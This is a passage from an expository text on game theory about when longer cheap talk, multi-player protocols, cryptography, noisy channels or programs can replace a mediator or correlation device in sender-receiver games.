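Andreas Blume proved in 2012 that correlated signals followed by a single message can replace the best mediator in this model too. His proof needed a new argument because there are infinitely many types. At a bias of 1/5, the earlier deck of cards also works, because the mediator only needs a report of "low" or "high". Eight cards are enough, two with action 0.2 and six with action 0.6. The card for "low" always has action 0.2, and the card for "high" has action 0.2 with probability 1/16.

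### Where longer talk is as good as a mediator

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that a second round of talk helps in this model. Goltsman and colleagues proved that for biases up to 1/8, it helps as much as a mediator. Take a bias of 1/10, where one message leaves a variance of 0.0308 and the mediator's bound is 0.03. The players can reach the bound as follows:

1. The sender says whether the state is below 0.2. If it is, the receiver takes action 0.1.
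2. If it isn't, the players hold a jointly controlled lottery. With probability 4/9 they stop, and he takes action 0.6.
3. Otherwise she says whether the state is below 0.4, and he takes action 0.3 or 0.7.

A sender at 0.2 has an ideal action of 0.3. If she says "below", her loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If she says "above", it is $\tfrac49 \cdot 0.3^2 = 0.04$, because she gets her ideal action if the talk continues. The lowest type always gets her ideal action, so the variance is 0.03. Correlated signals have no value at this bias, although a comparison with one message would suggest that they have some.

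This construction fails for biases above 1/8. To reach the bound, the lowest type must always get action $b$. In a conversation without a mediator, any type that ends up with this action must be willing to choose it. Apart from a single borderline type, only the lowest types are willing, and since their average must be $b$, they are the types between 0 and $2b$. The borderline type's ideal action is $3b$, so action $b$ misses it by $2b$. If she joined the higher types without further talk, the receiver would choose their average, $\tfrac12 + b$, which misses her ideal by $|\tfrac12 - 2b|$. By the equation above applied to their interval, further talk among the higher types could only reduce her expected loss. For biases above 1/8, $|\tfrac12 - 2b|$ is less than $2b$, so she would join them rather than accept $b$.

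The mediator avoids this problem by sometimes recommending the low action for high types, who would never ask for it themselves.

### Straight talk

For biases between 1/8 and $1/\sqrt8$ (about 0.354), Krishna and Morgan found a different kind of conversation that improves on one message. The best version at a bias of 1/5 works roughly as follows. If the state is between 0.137 and 0.970, the sender says so, and the receiver takes action 0.553. Otherwise he learns only that the state is very low or very high, and the players hold a lottery to decide whether to continue. With probability 0.41 they stop, and he takes action 0.233. If they continue, she tells him which it is, and he takes action 0.068 if the state is low or 0.985 if it is high.

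Moderate types don't claim to be extreme because the talk might stop. The lowest type finds an action of 0.233 acceptable because it is close to her ideal of 0.2. A very high type does badly if the talk stops but very well if it continues.

| Arrangement at a bias of 1/5 | Expected loss of the lowest type | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| One message | 0.0225 | 0.0608 |
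| Two-round conversation above | 0.0107 | 0.0569 |
| Correlated signals or a mediator | 0 | 0.0533 |

Correlated signals reduce the variance by 0.0075 compared with one message, but by only about 0.0036 compared with this two-round conversation, and longer talk can make that reduction smaller still. Chen and colleagues study what they call straight talk, in which each round ends the conversation if the sender sends a particular one of two messages or the lottery gives a particular one of two results. They show that for biases from 1/8 to $1/\sqrt8$, allowing one more round always makes the best straight talk better. The gains shrink, and the payoffs converge to that of the best infinitely long straight talk. In the job interview, by contrast, extra rounds achieved nothing as long as there was a deadline.

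| Bias | One message | Longer talk | Correlated signals or a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/8 | Informative | As good as a mediator | Informative |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | Informative | Better than one message | Better than any talk |
| 1/4 to $1/\sqrt8$ | Conveys nothing | Informative | Better than any talk |
| $1/\sqrt8$ to 1/2 | Conveys nothing | Straight talk conveys nothing | Informative |
| 1/2 and above | Conveys nothing | Conveys nothing | Conveys nothing |

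At a bias of 1/5, Chen and colleagues describe a two-round equilibrium that is not straight, because either of the first messages may lead to more talk. They prove that no two-round equilibrium beats the best straight talk, but don't know whether this holds for longer conversations. The sender's best Nash payoff is therefore still unknown for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, although her best correlated payoff has a simple formula.

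## Whether the players can replace the correlation device themselves

In the job interview, correlated signals raised the applicant's best payoff from 7 to 8.8, but an outsider had to print the two codebooks. If the applicant and the employer could produce the codebooks by talking, that talk would be part of a longer conversation, and no conversation can give her more than 7. So whenever correlated signals give the sender a higher payoff than talk can, the two players can't create those signals by talk alone.

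### Why talk between two players is not enough

The device's signals have to be both secret and correlated. A jointly controlled lottery gives both players the same result, so the result isn't secret. A private coin toss is secret, but it is independent of anything the other player knows. The players might hope to get signals that are both by tossing private coins and basing their messages on the results.

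Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the players' private coin tosses and $h$ the complete record of their conversation. The record $h$ arises exactly when $r_1$ leads player 1 to say her part of it and $r_2$ leads player 2 to say his. These are separate requirements, and the tosses were independent at the start, so

$$P(r_1, r_2 \mid h) = P(r_1 \mid h)\,P(r_2 \mid h).$$

Whatever the players still keep secret after talking is therefore unrelated.

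In the job interview, the codebooks have to match with probability 4/5. Suppose that after preliminary talk the applicant thinks the employer holds the first codebook with probability $q$. If $q$ is not 1/2, she uses whichever codebook he is more likely to hold, whatever her own instructions are. If $q$ is 1/2, the codebooks match only half the time, and he learns nothing from her message.

When nobody has private information, the players' actions after each conversation must form a Nash equilibrium, so talk can only produce averages of Nash payoffs. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin credit this result to Imre Bárány in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000). In the Chicken game in the first section, talk can give the two drivers at most 28/3 (about 9.33) in total, while the best correlation device gives them 10.5.

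### Help from other people

With three or more players, two can exchange messages that a third doesn't hear. *Mental Poker with Three or More Players* (Bárány and Füredi, 1983) uses this to let poker players deal cards fairly by telephone. Each player must know only their own hand, much as each must know only their own part of a correlated signal.

A method from Gerardi's *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (2000) can be adapted to Salamanca's example, where the sender gets 2 from talk and 2.5 with correlated signals. The correlation device in that example draws one of four equally likely cells.

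| Cell | Instruction to the sender | Receiver's response to $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type 1 sends $r$, type 2 sends $l$ | Action 3 |
| 2 | Type 1 sends $r$, type 2 sends $l$ | Action 4 |
| 3 | Both types send $r$ | Action 3 |
| 4 | Both types send $r$ | Action 3 |

Suppose two bystanders, Ann and Ben, replace the device, and everyone can talk to everyone else in private.

1. Ann assigns the numbers 1 to 4 to the cells in random order and keeps the order secret. Ben secretly picks one of the numbers at random, which determines the cell.
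2. Ann also gives each cell a random code from 1 to 4. She tells Ben which code belongs to which number, but not which cell.
3. Ben tells the receiver the code for the number he picked.
4. Ann tells the receiver which action each code stands for, and he looks up his own.

Ann's random choices might produce this list.

| Ben's number | Cell | Code | Receiver's response to $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Action 3 |
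| 2 | 1 | 4 | Action 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Action 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Action 4 |

If Ben picked 2, the receiver hears code 4 and learns that he should respond to $r$ with action 3. The receiver sees only the last two columns, so he can't tell whether the cell is 1, 3 or 4. Ben sees only the numbers and the codes. Ann sees the whole list but doesn't know which row Ben picked. The sender gets her instruction the same way, with a new set of codes. She and the receiver then hold the same signals the device would have sent, and neither bystander could tell her how the receiver will respond.

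This works if Ann and Ben don't care what the receiver does. If they do, Ben might pass on a false code. The main results for larger groups differ in how they deal with such lies.

In Bárány's *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992), two players send each message to a third. If the two versions differ, the third player stops the procedure. The players then check the earlier messages, identify the liar and hold that player's payoff as low as they can. With four or more players, this procedure reproduces any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. Forges's "Universal Mechanisms" (1990) uses the same procedure to reproduce communication equilibria in games with private information, also with at least four players.

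Gerardi points out two weaknesses in these procedures. The punishment may hurt the players who carry it out, and a player who receives two different messages may prefer not to report it. Ben-Porath (2003), in *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information*, avoids the first weakness by using an equilibrium of the original game as the punishment. Three players are then enough, but the game must have an equilibrium without communication in which every type of every player gets less than with the mediator.

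Gerardi's own procedure doesn't need punishments. Three players send each message to a fourth, who follows the majority, so a single liar changes nothing. The procedure requires at least five players. It is also less vulnerable to honest mistakes than Bárány's. If each sender garbles 5% of messages, independently of the others, two senders disagree up to about 10% of the time, which would stop Bárány's procedure. Majority rule can fail only if at least two of the three senders garble the same message, which happens less than 1% of the time.

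Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, reduce the number of players needed from five to four by running eleven procedures at once. In one, everybody talks to everybody. In each of six others, a different pair of players never communicate directly, and in each of the remaining four, a different player never speaks. The players use the first procedure if nobody has cheated in it. Otherwise they look for one of the six in which nobody has cheated. If there is none, they can work out who cheated, and they use the procedure in which that player was silent. Cheating therefore doesn't change the odds of any outcome.

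| Result | Players | Main assumptions | What talk can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bárány | 4 or more | No private information, harsh punishments | Correlated equilibria |
| Forges's 1990 article | 4 or more | Harsh punishments | Communication equilibria |
| Ben-Porath | 3 or more | An equilibrium that is worse for every type | Communication equilibria |
| Gerardi | 5 or more | Every combination of types is possible | Communication equilibria |
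| Laclau and colleagues | 4 | Private channels and public announcements | Essentially all correlated equilibria, with an extension to private information |

Three players are also enough in games where everyone always has the same information, including repeated games. Heller, Solan and Tomala (2012) prove in *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information* that talk can then achieve every payoff that a mediator can.

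Players may also cheat in groups. Heller, in *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol*, constructs a procedure that withstands cheating by any group of fewer than half the players, and shows that in general no procedure withstands cheating by half of them. This fits the two-player limit, since one player is half of two.

The number of informed people matters too. Arieli and colleagues use results from computer science to show that if a receiver hears from at least three senders who can talk privately, a mediator adds nothing to long cheap talk. With two senders, a mediator may still help some of the players but can't make all three better off than in every equilibrium of long cheap talk. If a mediator's plan did, the three players could reproduce it by talking, using one of those equilibria to punish anyone who cheated.

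### Two players with limited computing power

Two players can create correlated signals themselves if they have objects such as urns or envelopes. Ben-Porath showed in 1998 that these are enough in games without private information. For Salamanca's example, the players could write the two instructions for each cell on separate slips and seal them in a pair of envelopes. Each player shuffles the four pairs out of the other's sight. They then take the top pair, and each opens one envelope.

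Dodis and colleagues replace the envelopes with encryption. They need a type of encryption in which anyone can change how an encrypted value looks without knowing the value or altering it. With the receiver preparing the list, their procedure would work as follows:

1. The receiver shuffles the four cells, encrypts both instructions in each and sends the list to the sender.
2. She picks one line at random. She changes the appearance of the receiver's encrypted instruction on that line and sends it back.
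3. He decrypts it and learns his instruction, but he can't tell which line it came from.
4. He then reveals the sender's instruction on every line, together with the random numbers he used to encrypt it. She reads the instruction on the line she picked and checks that it matches what he sent at first.

In the first two steps, each player also has to give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they followed the rules without revealing the shuffle or the choice of line. The players can combine these proofs with the other steps, so the whole procedure takes only five messages.

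The argument about independent secrets still holds, because a sender with unlimited computing power could decrypt the receiver's instruction. Suppose that in Salamanca's example a sender of type 2 has the instruction under which the two types send different messages. She would send $r$ if she saw that the receiver was going to take action 3, and $l$ otherwise. This would raise her expected payoff from 2 to 2.5.

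Dodis and colleagues therefore weaken the definition of equilibrium. In a computational Nash equilibrium, players can use only strategies that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time, which may grow with the length $n$ of the encryption key but no faster than some power of $n$. If $\sigma^*$ is the equilibrium and $\sigma_i'$ is any other such strategy for player $i$, then

$$u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}^*) \le u_i(\sigma^*) + \varepsilon(n),$$

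where $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every $c$. A player can always try to guess the key, so a tiny expected gain remains. Dodis and colleagues prove that, if secure two-party protocols exist, two players can achieve the payoffs of every correlated equilibrium in this sense. Their proof covers games without private information. Amparo Urbano and José Vila obtained a similar result in 2002 and extended the approach to private information in 2004.

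A player who has learned their own instruction might refuse to finish the procedure. This is a serious problem in cryptography, but here the other player can punish the one who quits, because the two still have a game to play. In Salamanca's example, the punishment can be to stop communicating, which is a credible threat because silence is an equilibrium. The sender then gets 0 instead of at least 2. The receiver gets 3.6, whereas if he continues he expects either 3.8 or 5, depending on his instruction.

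In other games, the harshest punishment may also hurt the player who carries it out. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* offers a variant of the procedure that doesn't depend on such threats, but it works only for some correlated equilibria.

### Noisy channels

An unreliable line can also replace the device. Suppose the applicant in the job interview names the position she wants over a line that swaps B and C one time in five. The employer hears her true favourite with probability 4/5, as with the mediator, so she gets 8.8. She can't remove the noise, and the employer can ignore anything she says afterwards.

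The players can use the same line to produce the codebooks before the interview. The employer picks one of the two codebooks at random and sends its name to the applicant. She uses the codebook whose name she hears, and it matches his pick with probability 4/5. The employer can't gain by choosing the codebook differently, because her messages are equally informative whichever one he picks.

Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura compared noisy talk with ordinary cheap talk in 2007, using the uniform-quadratic model. For a bias of 1/5, noisy talk can do as well as the best mediator, described in the previous section. Suppose the sender stays silent if the state is below 0.2 and sends a message if it is higher, but the line loses one message in sixteen. The receiver takes action 0.2 if no message arrives and 0.6 if one does. In each state, these actions have the same probabilities as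 under the best mediator.

Only some kinds of noise work, however. In Salamanca's example, the mediator sometimes recommends action 3 and otherwise reveals the report. If a lost message replaced that recommendation, the sender could get the same effect by staying silent, and she would always do so because action 3 is her favourite.

### Signals first, then talk, when both players have private information

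If the players have no substitute for the correlation device, they still need it, but they may need it only once. For games with private information on both sides, Vida and Forges designed a device that hides which stage of the talk matters.

The device first gives each player a secret way to disguise their type. For every later stage, it also gives each player an encrypted recommendation for the other player, a label and a set of codes for checking messages. The two players' labels match at only one stage, which the device picks at random. The players proceed as follows:

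1. They announce their disguised types, which tells neither of them anything.
2. At each later stage, they simultaneously send each other the encrypted recommendations, their labels and the codes that go with them.
3. If a code is wrong, the other player ends the talk and punishes the cheat.
4. If the codes are right but the labels differ, the recommendations were meaningless and they go on to the next stage.
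5. If the labels match, the recommendations come from the mediator's rule, and each player decrypts and follows the one they received.

In the shared-secret game described earlier, honesty pays 3, and a player who is punished before learning the secret gets at most 1.75. No payoff exceeds 6. Let $z$ be the probability that the next stage is the one that matters and $m$ the number of possible codes. A player who sends a false message then expects at most

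$$\Bigl(1 - \frac1m\Bigr)\bigl[6z + 1.75(1-z)\bigr] + \frac6m.$$

With $z = 1/4$ and 100 codes, the bound is 2.84, so a player doesn't gain by cheating. The players then need four exchanges on average after announcing their disguised types. With $z = 1/2$, the bound rises to 3.90 and no longer rules out a gain from cheating.

Vida and Forges's theorem doesn't cover every mediated payoff, but correlated equilibria can come arbitrarily close to those it leaves out. So the best correlated payoff is still the solution of a linear programme, even though the conversation has no fixed length.

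Shorter conversations are sometimes enough. If each player can force a bad outcome on the other whatever their types, the device can fix the second stage in advance as the one that matters. Vida and Forges also consider players who can seal messages in envelopes and open them later. These players can prepare recommendations for many possible stages, open most of them to check for cheating, and use one that is still sealed. Four stages are then enough, even in the shared-secret game.

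### Programs in place of a mediator

A mediator mainly follows a fixed random rule, so a program might do the job instead. Corrao and Dai suggest that their mediator could be an algorithm that decides what to disclose, a fixed institutional procedure, or a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically). Gerardi objects that someone still has to program the machine, and that the players would do so in their own interest. This is less of a worry if both players can inspect the program before they use it, but they also have to be sure that its random choices are fair and secret.

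Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One Shot Public Mediated Talk*, study mediators that make no random choices. The players send private messages, and the mediator uses a fixed rule to turn these messages into a public announcement. The randomness comes from the players' messages. Gerardi notes that such mediators can reproduce both correlated and communication equilibria.

In the job interview, a simple program of this kind is enough. The applicant privately enters her type and a number from 0 to 4, and the employer privately enters a number from 0 to 4. If the two numbers add up to 0 or 5, the program announces the position the other type of applicant would prefer. Otherwise it announces the one preferred by the type she entered.

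If at least one player picks their number at random, the program switches positions with probability 1/5, so neither player can change these odds alone. The employer doesn't learn from his own number whether the program switched, so when he hears B, he believes with probability 4/5 that the applicant is type 1. Her expected payoff is again 8.8, although the program is public and makes no random choices.

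The entries must stay secret, which is a problem if the program runs on a public ledger. If the employer could read the applicant's entry, he would learn her type and her payoff would fall to 6. Her payoff would also fall to 6 if she could see his number before choosing hers, because she would then always avoid the switch, and the employer, knowing this, would treat the announcement as the truth.

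### Choosing the mediator after learning the state

The calculations so far assume that the mediator or device is in place before the sender learns the state. If the sender chooses it afterwards, the receiver may infer something about the state from her choice. Frédéric Koessler and Vasiliki Skreta studied this problem for persuasion in 2023. When the mediator can't verify the sender's report, part of the answer follows from earlier arguments.

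The sender can't raise its ex ante payoff above $C(p)$ by choosing the mediator after learning its type. The choice is just another message, and any type can make the same choice as any other. By the revelation principle, a mediator chosen in advance could therefore produce the same outcome.

Whether the sender can still get $C(p)$ depends on how the receiver responds if she picks a different mediator. Suppose her preferences don't depend on the state. The receiver can ignore any unexpected mediator and act on his prior belief. Every type then gets at most what it would get from silence, which is no more than $C(p)$. With the best mediator every type gets exactly $C(p)$, so no type wants to choose another one. In Salamanca's example, an unexpected choice would lower the sender's payoff from 2.5 to 0.

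If the types have different preferences, the receiver can still threaten to act as if the expected mediator had received a report of some particular type. No type would gain from this, since honesty was already at least as good as making that report. But he might not want to carry out the threat. In the job interview, he would have to randomise between positions B and C, and no single belief makes both optimal. A better threat there is to refuse to hire anyone, which is optimal for him at a prior of 1/2 and gives both types 0 instead of 8.8.

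A stricter definition of equilibrium might not let the receiver keep his prior after an unexpected choice, and might require him to consider which type had the most to gain from that choice. This makes no difference if the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, because all types can then gain the same amount from whatever the receiver does next.
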